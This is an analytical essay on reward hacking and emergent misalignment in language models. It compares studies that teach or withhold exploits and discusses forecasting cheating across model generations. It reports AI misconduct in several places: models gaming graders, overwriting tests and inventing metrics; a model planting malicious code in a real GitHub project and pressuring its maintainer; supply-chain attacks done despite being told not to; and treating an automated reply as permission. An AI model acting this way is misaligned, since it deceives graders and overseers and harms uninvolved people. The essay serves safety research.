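| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

Golechha and colleagues dropped two of Anthropic's six tests as unsuitable for open models, but each overall score equals the sum of the four remaining rates divided by six. Dividing by four would raise the highest score from 12.8% to about 19%. One test, Frame Colleague, accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points behind that score.

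For comparison, the researchers ran the same RL with the hacks disabled, so a model could earn the reward for passing the tests only by solving the problem. In the document runs, Olmo 32B scored significantly higher overall than its no-hack baseline. The evidence for Olmo 7B is weaker, even in the run that scored 65% on Frame Colleague, because its baseline had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Both models scored significantly above their baselines on Frame Colleague alone. In the prompt runs, most models scored above the baseline on the two role-plays, but GPT-OSS 120B barely did.

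The documents could also cause misalignment without any hacking. Training on them significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before RL began, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect for its model. A tester who compares a taught model only with the original could therefore mistake an effect of the documents for an effect of hacking.

Documents seem to have been worse than prompts for Olmo 7B, which scored 10.0% and 12.8% with documents and 4.3% with prompts. For Olmo 32B, there was almost no difference in these runs. The Olmo 7B comparison is uncertain because the prompt runs started from a version of the model with different training. Olmo 7B also scored 4.0% in a prompt run with a different training setting. When a reader asked about that setting, the researchers confirmed that the model had not learned to hack under it. If this was the same run, a model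 that didn't hack scored almost as high as one that did.

### How detailed were the hints?

The setting was the KL penalty, which reduces the reward when a model's outputs drift too far from those of the model it started as. Golechha and colleagues tried four strengths of the penalty when they compared styles of hint on Olmo 32B. Weak penalties made hacking more consistent, as did the detailed English descriptions mentioned earlier.

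The most misaligned model in this sweep, though, came from a run with no penalty and what appears to have been the subtle hint, rather than a detailed description. It scored 8.6% overall, compared with 4.9% for complete code and no penalty. The researchers had suspected that a model given code might learn to copy it, with little effect on its behaviour elsewhere. If so, leaving more of the work to the model would increase emergent misalignment, and a model that found the exploit alone might turn out more misaligned than one that was taught it.

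One sweep is limited evidence for that conclusion. It has no reported repeat runs, and the two document runs of Olmo 7B, which differed only in the random seed, scored 26 percentage points apart on Frame Colleague.

Some evidence suggests that the taught hacks had become habits. When a reader removed all of one trained model's written reasoning before letting it answer, the model still hacked in 20 of 20 attempts. A model can memorise three hacks that work on every problem, and then it no longer needs to think about how the tests work.

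### Models that found the hacks during RL

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (July 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, without hints or documents. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. The researchers helped by building or modifying many of the tasks to be hackable and by arranging the training to encourage exploration, but the models had to work out for themselves what the flaws were and how to exploit them.

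One set of tasks used different kinds of tests for different problems so that no single trick would always work. Both models still found one that did, which was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. This never became the main hack. GPT-OSS more often overwrote the tests or read the expected answers and printed them, while Kimi usually wrote the expected answers directly into its code. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it could cheat, but the researchers never saw Kimi do this.

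The models nevertheless showed almost no broader misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov ran Anthropic's six tests before and after training, and the scores stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption both before and after. On questions about the models' character and views, misaligned answers stayed at around 1%. An automated auditor found no significant differences between the original and trained versions of GPT-OSS.

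They also tried to provoke emergent misalignment by adding a prompt, partway through training, that called reward hacking evil and forbade it absolutely. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered, because it still earned rewards. After about 50 steps the models were no more misaligned than before. This is weak evidence against the idea that Golechha and colleagues' models became worse by learning to disobey their prompts, which also asked them not to hack. The evidence is weak because the models in this experiment had already learned to hack when the prohibition was added, and their reasoning never mentioned the prohibition.

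A production training run gave a similar result, but successful hacking stayed very rare, so there was little for misalignment to emerge from. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined part of o3's RL from before any safety training. The model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded and monitored, but OpenAI found no sign of a malicious persona and no misaligned answers on two of Anthropic's tests. The model also continued to misbehave often in several tests of deception and sabotage, which shows that a model can lack a malicious persona and still do things its developers wouldn't want.

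### Trying one exploit and stopping

Yudelson and Ivanov also tested their trained models in environments the models had not trained on. The models attempted hacks much more often than the original models did, and sometimes invented new ones. One task was meant to test whether a model would speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed. The model mostly found a different hack, doing the long calculations before the timer started.

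Often, though, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, whether or not it had worked. In a maze task, a model could find the file that computed its reward by searching the file system. It rarely looked, but the few times it found the file, it exploited the flaw successfully. P(finds) was therefore low in this task, while P(uses, given found) was high.

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a toolkit of hacks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to seek reward. A general drive should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be exploited, but the gains were large in some environments and absent in others. The training also slightly penalized long answers, which may have taught the models to give up early.

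RL on hackable tasks made GPT-OSS and Kimi more willing to hack, but it doesn't seem to have made them as persistent as the strongest models in the security tests described earlier. Those models kept working on a flaw for hours and changed their approach when it failed. We might expect a weak model that found exploits in training to be a better stand-in for a strong one than a model that only read about them, but it may still lack the strong model's persistence.

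Teaching can also affect different models differently. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 35% of the test problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The same examples seem to have taught both models how to exploit problems, but only GPT-OSS to do so often without being asked.

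### Do documents make hacking part of a character?

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that synthetic documents may help cause emergent misalignment. Documents about reward hacking present it as a single named concept, which a model may associate with malicious AI. When RL then rewards a hack, the model may learn that it is a reward hacker and adopt a malicious AI's other traits. A model that finds the same hacks as ways to pass tests might learn only a set of useful tricks.

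This would explain the broad pattern across the studies. Anthropic and Golechha and colleagues both used documents, and found strong misalignment and some misalignment respectively, while Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents and found almost no misalignment. It also fits Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi both became misaligned when fine-tuned on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, which shows that neither model is immune to emergent misalignment.

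But the prompt runs at Anthropic and at the AI Security Institute also produced some misalignment, and those models never saw the documents. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge this, and reply that describing hacks in a prompt may evoke the same concept. That is possible, but their claim would then cover any mention of hacking, not just documents. Golechha and colleagues' documents also neither stressed nor played down a connection between hacking and misalignment, so the models would have to have learned most of that association in their original training.

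GPT-OSS 120B, the only model that both groups trained, gives a better reason for doubt. When Golechha and colleagues taught it the hacks by prompt, its misalignment hardly rose above the no-hack baseline. When it had both the documents and the prompt, it learned to hack and its misalignment score fell significantly. Yudelson and Ivanov taught it no exploits and found almost no misalignment either. So hacking seems to have had little wider effect on this model, whether or not the researchers supplied the exploits. The contrast between the two studies comes mainly from the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov didn't train.

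### Documents that approve of hacking

If documents can give a model a bad association with hacking, perhaps they can also give it a good one. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote roughly 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to discover and fix flaws. One group of models trained on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, and another group didn't. Both groups then went through the same RL on hackable coding problems, with hints about the hacks in the prompt.

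The documents seemed to work, in that the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates, and rated its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. But after RL, the models trained on the documents were more misaligned than those that weren't. Averaged over ten measures, where higher means more misaligned, the four runs with documents scored 0.37 to 0.55, and the five without scored 0.25 to 0.36.

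Some of this difference existed before RL, because the documents alone had raised the rate of misbehaviour in Monitor Disruption from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny therefore also calculated the scores without that test. On this measure, RL with working hacks raised the score from 0.265 to 0.298 without documents, and from 0.298 to 0.432 with them, which is about four times the increase. When the researchers closed the loopholes, RL raised the document-trained model's score only to 0.334, so most of its increase seems to depend on hacking.

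A similar message had the opposite effect when it came in the prompt. When the prompt during RL stated that hacking was acceptable in this case, the models learned to hack but didn't become broadly misaligned. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues tried such prompts on Olmo 7B and saw no clear benefit, but their misalignment rates were too low and their error margins too wide to conclude much.

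Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their favourable tone, strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment. This is plausible, since a document that defends reward hacking usually has to mention why people worry about it. One of their sample documents opens with the famous case of a game-playing AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points, and describes the case as a warning.

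A second experiment shows more directly that documents can shape what hacking does to a model. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that hack rewards also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama's answers to ethical questions became substantially more focused on consequences only when it had both trained on these documents and learned to hack.

This supports the general idea behind Yudelson and Ivanov's suggestion, because the documents linked hacking to a trait and the trait appeared once the model hacked. It doesn't show that documents that only explain how an exploit works would link hacking to a malicious trait. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of problems, and they didn't train a comparison group on unrelated documents. Every version of the model received hints, so the study didn't test what happens when a model finds the exploit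 itself.

Their result should still worry testers who use synthetic documents. The documents can change how the model responds to later training, and testers who question the model before that training may expect the opposite of what then happens. This can happen even though the method looks realistic, since a future model may well have read about an exploit before RL begins.

### Other differences between the two main studies

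The studies by Golechha and colleagues and by Yudelson and Ivanov differ in much more than whether they taught the hacks.

| | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Olmo 7B and 32B, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 |
| Knowledge supplied | Prompt, documents or both | None |
| Tasks | Programming-contest problems | Mostly software-engineering tasks, many of them built to be hackable |
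| Hacks | Three, which work on every problem | Many, most of which work only on some problems |
| KL penalty | None in the document runs, several strengths in the prompt runs | None |

Training on a wider variety of hacks could increase or decrease emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expect an increase, because a model that can't memorise a few tricks may have to learn to seek reward in general. Yudelson and Ivanov expected this too, but their results led them to consider the reverse. They suggest that a model may come to see itself as a cheat when one trick always works, but may just learn the tricks separately when there are many. They admit that this explanation is partly after the fact. They also doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's, which produced strong misalignment.

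The KL penalty probably doesn't explain why Yudelson and Ivanov found so little misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that with a higher penalty, models often hacked while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt. They saw more misalignment without the penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, which should have made misalignment more likely in their study.

It is harder to rule out that the models were trained too little. Kimi was difficult to train, and GPT-OSS began to produce random text near the end of its run, so the researchers discarded that part. They say their result is almost no evidence that reward hacking won't lead to dangerous misalignment in future models. Their tests may also have missed some misalignment. One reader suggested looking for misbehaviour in contexts that resemble the training, since a model may be misaligned there but not in ordinary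 conversation.

Published results may overstate how often reward hacking leads to misalignment. Another reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several groups, some of them before Anthropic's study, tried to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to reward hack in RL, and didn't publish because they failed. Nobody can check this from published work, but failed experiments often go unpublished. If the report is true, the positive results with taught exploits may be unusual.

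### What a matched comparison would need

A fair comparison needs a model that can find the exploits without help, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the taught models with. The researchers should first train this model without hints and record which exploits it finds. They can then write hints and documents about those exploits and repeat the RL with the same starting model, tasks and settings. Another group of models should train on an equal number of documents about unrelated programming topics, to show what document training does by itself.

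Each group also needs a no-hack baseline, in which the loopholes are closed but nothing else changes. If M is a group's misalignment score after RL, the effect of hacking in that group is

D = M(hacks work) − M(hacks blocked).

The relevant comparison is between D for the taught models and D for those that found the exploits. The subtraction removes any misalignment that comes from the documents or from RL in general. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, without Monitor Disruption, D for the document-trained models is 0.432 − 0.334 = 0.098. If D were also about 0.1 for models that found the same hacks themselves, documents would look like a reasonable substitute for discovery, at least for this purpose. If it were close to zero, most of the apparent effect of hacking would depend on how the models had learned the hacks.

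The amount of hacking should match too. Taught models usually start to hack earlier, so after 300 steps they may have received many more rewards for it. The researchers could instead compare the models after equal numbers of rewarded hacks. They should also decide in advance which snapshot of each model to test. Golechha and colleagues mostly picked a snapshot by hand from just after hacking had peaked. Each group also needs several runs, because two nearly identical runs of Olmo 7B differed so much.

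Choosing a model for this experiment is hard. GPT-OSS 120B can find hacks by itself, but hacking did not make it much more misaligned in either study. If D is near zero in every group, the experiment can't show whether teaching matters. Olmo 32B is more likely to show an effect, but Golechha and colleagues trained it to hack only with hints or documents, so someone would first have to test whether it can discover the exploits unaided.

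## Would a stronger model have the same reasons to use the exploit?

A stronger agent that can sort a list might have no use for the equality trick, even if it learned the trick exactly as a weaker agent did. Greater capability removes some of the need to cheat, but the training that makes a model stronger may change what the model pursues. A stronger model should also understand better what its users wanted and what harm an exploit would do, which could lead it either to hold back or to exploit the users deliberately.

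### When honest work is hard

Suppose a model can do a share s of some set of tasks honestly, and knows an exploit that would pass any of them. It then uses the exploit at the rate

P(uses) = s × P(uses, given it can do the task) + (1 − s) × P(uses, given it can't).

Suppose a weaker agent can do 40% of its tasks, and cheats on 10% of the tasks it can do and 60% of those it can't. Its overall cheating rate is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 40%. A stronger agent that can do 95% of the same tasks, and cheats at the same rate on each kind, has an overall rate of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 12.5%. A forecast based on the weaker agent would be more than three times the stronger agent's actual rate, even though the two are equally likely to cheat on a task they can do, and equally likely to cheat on one they can't. If the stronger agent is given harder tasks, of which it can do only 40%, its overall rate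 is again 40%.

Thaman's benchmark gives some evidence that difficulty matters in this way. Every task has an honest solution, and he also made harder versions with decoys, two to ten times as much data, and tighter limits on time and memory. The shortcuts stayed the same. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. The table shows seven of the 13 models.

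| Model | Success rate | Hacking, standard tasks | Hacking, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models hacked more on the harder tasks, though the increases for the two Claude 4.5 models are too small to be statistically significant individually. A tester who had seen only the standard tasks might have concluded that these two models don't hack. Need may not fully explain the increases. An agent that takes twice as many steps also has more chances to come across a shortcut, so P(finds) may have risen too.

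Need for the exploit also can't easily explain why hacking rates differ so much between models. Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, while o3 hacked in 11.8% of runs, even though their success rates were almost the same. Success rates are an imperfect measure of honest ability, because a run that copies the right answer from a metadata file still counts as correct. But when Thaman hid the grader's files and tightened the checks, hacking across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents seem to have gained little from their shortcuts, either because they could have done the work properly or because the shortcuts hadn't produced correct results anyway.

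An agent may also cheat because it can't tell whether its honest work is good enough. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, hacking was rare in chains of one or two tasks and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or limits the agent can't test. He suggests that agents take more shortcuts once they can no longer verify their own work. A stronger agent would do better work, but it might not be able to see the hidden data either.

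People also tend to give stronger models harder work, so the need to cheat may not decline much between generations. A tester can allow for this by choosing tasks that the weaker model completes about as often as the stronger one is likely to complete its own. A tester can also use tasks with no honest solution, like those in *ImpossibleBench*. Every model has the same need to cheat on an impossible task, so any difference in how often weak and strong models cheat must have another cause. However, cheating rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how often a strong model would cheat on tasks it can do.

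### What the extra training teaches

Much of the recent improvement in language models comes from reasoning training, a form of RL in which a model writes out its reasoning and earns rewards for correct answers, mostly to maths and coding problems. To see what this does to cheating, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. The second model in each pair came from the first by way of reasoning training. It gamed the task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases between 32% and 170%. (An increase of 170% would take a rate from 10% to 27%.)

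The increase was smallest in the OLMo pair, where the first model had already trained on reasoning written by two RL-trained models and may have picked up some of their habits. Across the pairs, exploitation rose by an average of 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with coding. We would expect a larger rise with coding if the models had learned to exploit coding problems during training, but they might also have learned a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the researchers couldn't inspect the training.

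Part of the increase comes from ability rather than motive. In one setting, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and a script checks only the format of the answers. Some of the models without reasoning training struggled to get far enough in this setting to cheat. However, these settings mostly involve easy exploits, so if the stronger model in a pair preferred complicated ones, the comparison might not have shown it.

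The difference between Thaman's two DeepSeek models is much larger, with hack rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero hacked far more in all four families of tasks, so one unusual task can't explain the gap. But the models differ in more than the amount of RL. After pretraining, V3 learned mainly from examples of good answers, which may have taught it to do what users expect. R1-Zero skipped that training and went straight into RL. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

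DeepSeek models also appear in the other study, where the increase from V3 to R1 was only 56%. R1 and R1-Zero are different models and the tasks also differed, so we can't say how much of the contrast comes from training. But the contrast does mean that testers have no standard correction for the RL that the stronger model will receive, such as doubling the weaker model's rate.

Developers can also reverse a trend toward more hacking. In Thaman's results, success rates rose across three successive Claude Sonnet models, from 82.0% to 84.0% to 86.2%, but hacking rates were 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.9% for 3.7 and 0% for 4.5. A tester who had seen only the first two models might reasonably have predicted that the third would hack more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic had traced some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding problems to RL that rewarded it. A developer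 who knows this can change the next model's training. Testers can't predict such a decision by giving the current model an exploit, and a worrying result may even lead the developer to make it.

### Understanding what was intended

An agent that doesn't realise it is cheating might stop if it understood the task better. In the benchmark runs where models showed their reasoning, Thaman found that they explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually by treating the shortcut as sensible or efficient. One agent reasoned that a metadata folder probably contained precomputed summaries, and that reading it would be quicker than scanning the logs. It may have considered this good engineering. Another agent planned to generate "plausible metrics" for a machine-learning pipeline it hadn't run. It must have known the numbers would be invented, so a better understanding of the task might not have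 changed its mind.

Letting a model think for longer can make it more capable without new training. If models cheat on impulse, longer thinking should give them time to reconsider, but if they cheat by working out what the grader rewards, it should lead them to cheat more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. All six cheated more with high effort, but in three of them the difference was within the error bars.

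More reasoning seems to have made cheating slightly more common overall, but the effect depended on the model and the setting. In one setting, the model is told to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but it can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. With more reasoning, the Claude models logged the invalid sale less often, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged it more often. Each of the six models cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting.

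The clearest evidence of a capable model understanding the harm and going ahead anyway comes from a security test in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5, a powerful Anthropic model, tried to get malicious code into a real software project on GitHub and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. This also failed, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

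AISI later gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and let it continue. The investigators edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, but the model attacked as often as before. When they asked it whether going ahead would cause harm, it often said yes and then went ahead. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model sometimes justified itself by wrongly calling its targets simulated, but never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Honest confusion should produce some errors in both directions. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, and saw it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company.

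Anthropic found something similar when it investigated another incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security exercise. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had seen during the run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so badly while it had a task to finish.

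These results suggest that a stronger model could know more about the harm than a weaker one and still be no more restrained. But they don't show that this gets worse as capability grows. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, and was lowest in Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, both newer than Mythos 5. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to RL reduced the bias. Mythos 5 may therefore be unusual among strong models.

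A weaker model can also respond well to information that a stronger one ignores. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

A tester can measure this responsiveness by running the supplied-exploit test with and without a clear statement of what the task's designers want and who the exploit would harm. Suppose an agent uses the exploit in 40% of runs without the statement and 5% with it. Much of its cheating then seems to depend on not knowing or not thinking about these things, and a stronger agent that worked them out for itself might cheat less. If the rate stays near 40% with the statement, there is little reason to hope that better understanding would reduce the cheating.

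### Successive models in the same setting

The best way to see how these influences combine is to give successive models the same test. AISI has done this with OpenAI's models in two settings and found a different trend in each.

In the first, agents solved security exercises with clear rules and an intended solution, and AISI counted how often they broke the rules or took a shortcut. The Decoder reports the rates. In the second, AISI measured how often agents completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software the target relies on. That software was outside the scope of the test, and the whole environment was simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports these figures.

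| Model, oldest first | Cheated in security exercises | Completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no figure | 29.2% |

The cheating rate in the exercises hardly changed across three models, although GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.4 at exploiting software flaws in *ExploitGym*. The rate for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 cases in 475 runs, so if the other models had a similar number of runs, the small differences between them could easily be chance. Two Anthropic models also had similar rates, at 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for the much more capable Mythos Preview. In this setting, a tester could have roughly predicted the next model's cheating rate from an older model's.

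The same method would have failed badly in the second setting, where GPT-5.5 would have given a forecast of zero. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed the attack itself after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI had thus supplied a situation in which honest methods had already failed, but not the exploit.

We can't attribute the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% to a change in motive, because Astra is also far better at this kind of work. The count includes only completed attacks, which require the model to choose suitable software, write the malicious code and deceive a reviewer into accepting it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in another AISI test, on a well-defended simulated company network, Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every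 run.

To see how much ability could explain, suppose that both models start an attack in 30% of runs. If Astra then succeeds 97% of the time and Sol 21%, their completion rates would be

Astra: 0.30 × 0.97 ≈ 29%,
Sol: 0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 6%.

These are close to the real figures, yet the two models are equally willing. The same figures could arise if the models were equally skilled but Astra started attacks almost five times as often. Counting attempts would help separate these possibilities, but it wouldn't measure willingness alone, since a model may not start an attack it doesn't expect to complete.

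Some evidence suggests that the models' attitudes differ as well. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Perhaps Astra understood better than the older models that the attack needed approval, but this didn't reliably stop it from attacking.

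OpenAI, by contrast, says its alignment evaluations show that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still be more likely to carry out one ambitious attack. AISI also warns that Astra may have detected that its environment was simulated, in which case it may have had less reason to hold back than it would on a real network.

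In an experiment by Anthropic, newer models behaved better than an older one, even though all of them had the same need to break the rules. Anthropic recreated features of the incidents in a simulated exercise that no model could solve without going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Need can't explain the difference, and the newer models probably didn't lack the skill, so the most likely cause is a change in training. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one.

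A model can also do much more damage than its predecessors for the same ordinary reason. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's reconstruction was that the agents wanted to understand how their test was scored.

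### A direct test across generations

To test the premise directly, researchers would give an older model an exploit, record how often it uses it, and compare this with a newer model that finds the same exploit unaided. They should also give the exploit to the newer model in a separate set of runs. This yields three rates:

A = P(older model uses, given supplied),
B = P(newer model uses, given supplied),
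C = P(newer model uses, given found).

A is the forecast and C is what the tester wanted to know. The error in the forecast is

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C).

The first difference, A − B, compares two models that received the exploit in the same way. If both models can carry it out, the difference reflects changes in need, training and understanding. The second, B − C, compares two ways the same model can get the exploit. It includes the effect of the hint and the selection effect described earlier, in which runs that find an exploit tend to be those where the model is more inclined to cheat.

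Without B, the researchers could mistake a coincidence for success. Suppose A is 30%, B is 50% and C is 30%. The forecast is right only because two errors cancel out. The newer model's greater willingness to cheat raises the rate by 20 points, and finding the exploit itself, without the hint, lowers it by 20 points. With a different exploit, the two errors might add up.

Researchers can separate need from the other influences by also running both models with the loophole closed, to measure how often each model can complete each task honestly. They can then recalculate A and B using only the tasks that both models nearly always complete. If the difference between the models disappears, need probably caused it, but if it remains, training or understanding is a more likely cause.

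The newer model has to find the exploit often enough to give a precise estimate of C. If it finds the exploit in 200 runs and uses it in 60 of them, C is 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With only 20 finds, the margin is about 20 points. A model that stops searching after its first idea, as the ones that Yudelson and Ivanov trained often did, might need thousands of runs. The researchers also have to decide when a model has found an exploit without using it. They would mostly have to rely on its written reasoning, but in Thaman's benchmark 28% of exploits came with no explicit rationale. If models often don't mention the exploits they find but don't use, the researchers will miss some of those cases and C will be too high.

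Researchers could start now by taking exploits that current models have found by themselves and giving them to older models that are still available. They would already know that a stronger model finds these exploits, so this would be a fairly clean test of whether it has the same reasons to use them as the older model. However, it would make supplied-exploit tests look better than they are in practice, where testers also have to guess which exploits a stronger model will find.

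Testing a forecast on a future model is more realistic but harder to control. Once researchers publish an exploit, the newer model may read about it in training, and its developer may train the model not to use it. After its incidents, Anthropic added tests aimed at the same behaviours and renewed its efforts to remove training environments that encourage them. These changes are good for safety, but they mean a lower rate of exploit use in the next model wouldn't prove the original forecast wrong. Researchers could keep some exploits private and write down their forecasts before the newer model exists.

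One published experiment that makes part of this comparison is a replay of the GitHub incident. Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of reruns. Kumari reports that three other models, tested under similar conditions, did so in 0% to 13%. A tester who had used any of those three as a stand-in for Mythos 5 would have forecast a rate of 13% at most. Unlike a hint, though, a transcript also gives the model a long record of work and failed attempts to continue from.

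Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested pairs of models in a way that is closer to comparing A and B. In the multiple-choice setting described earlier, for example, both models in a pair get the exploit from the prompt. Reasoning training raised the average exploitation rate in seven of the eight settings. This is fairly good evidence that A is often lower than B when the newer model has had more of this training, so a forecast from the older model would tend to be too low. To complete the test, the researchers would have to remove the hints and measure C after the newer models found the exploits themselves.
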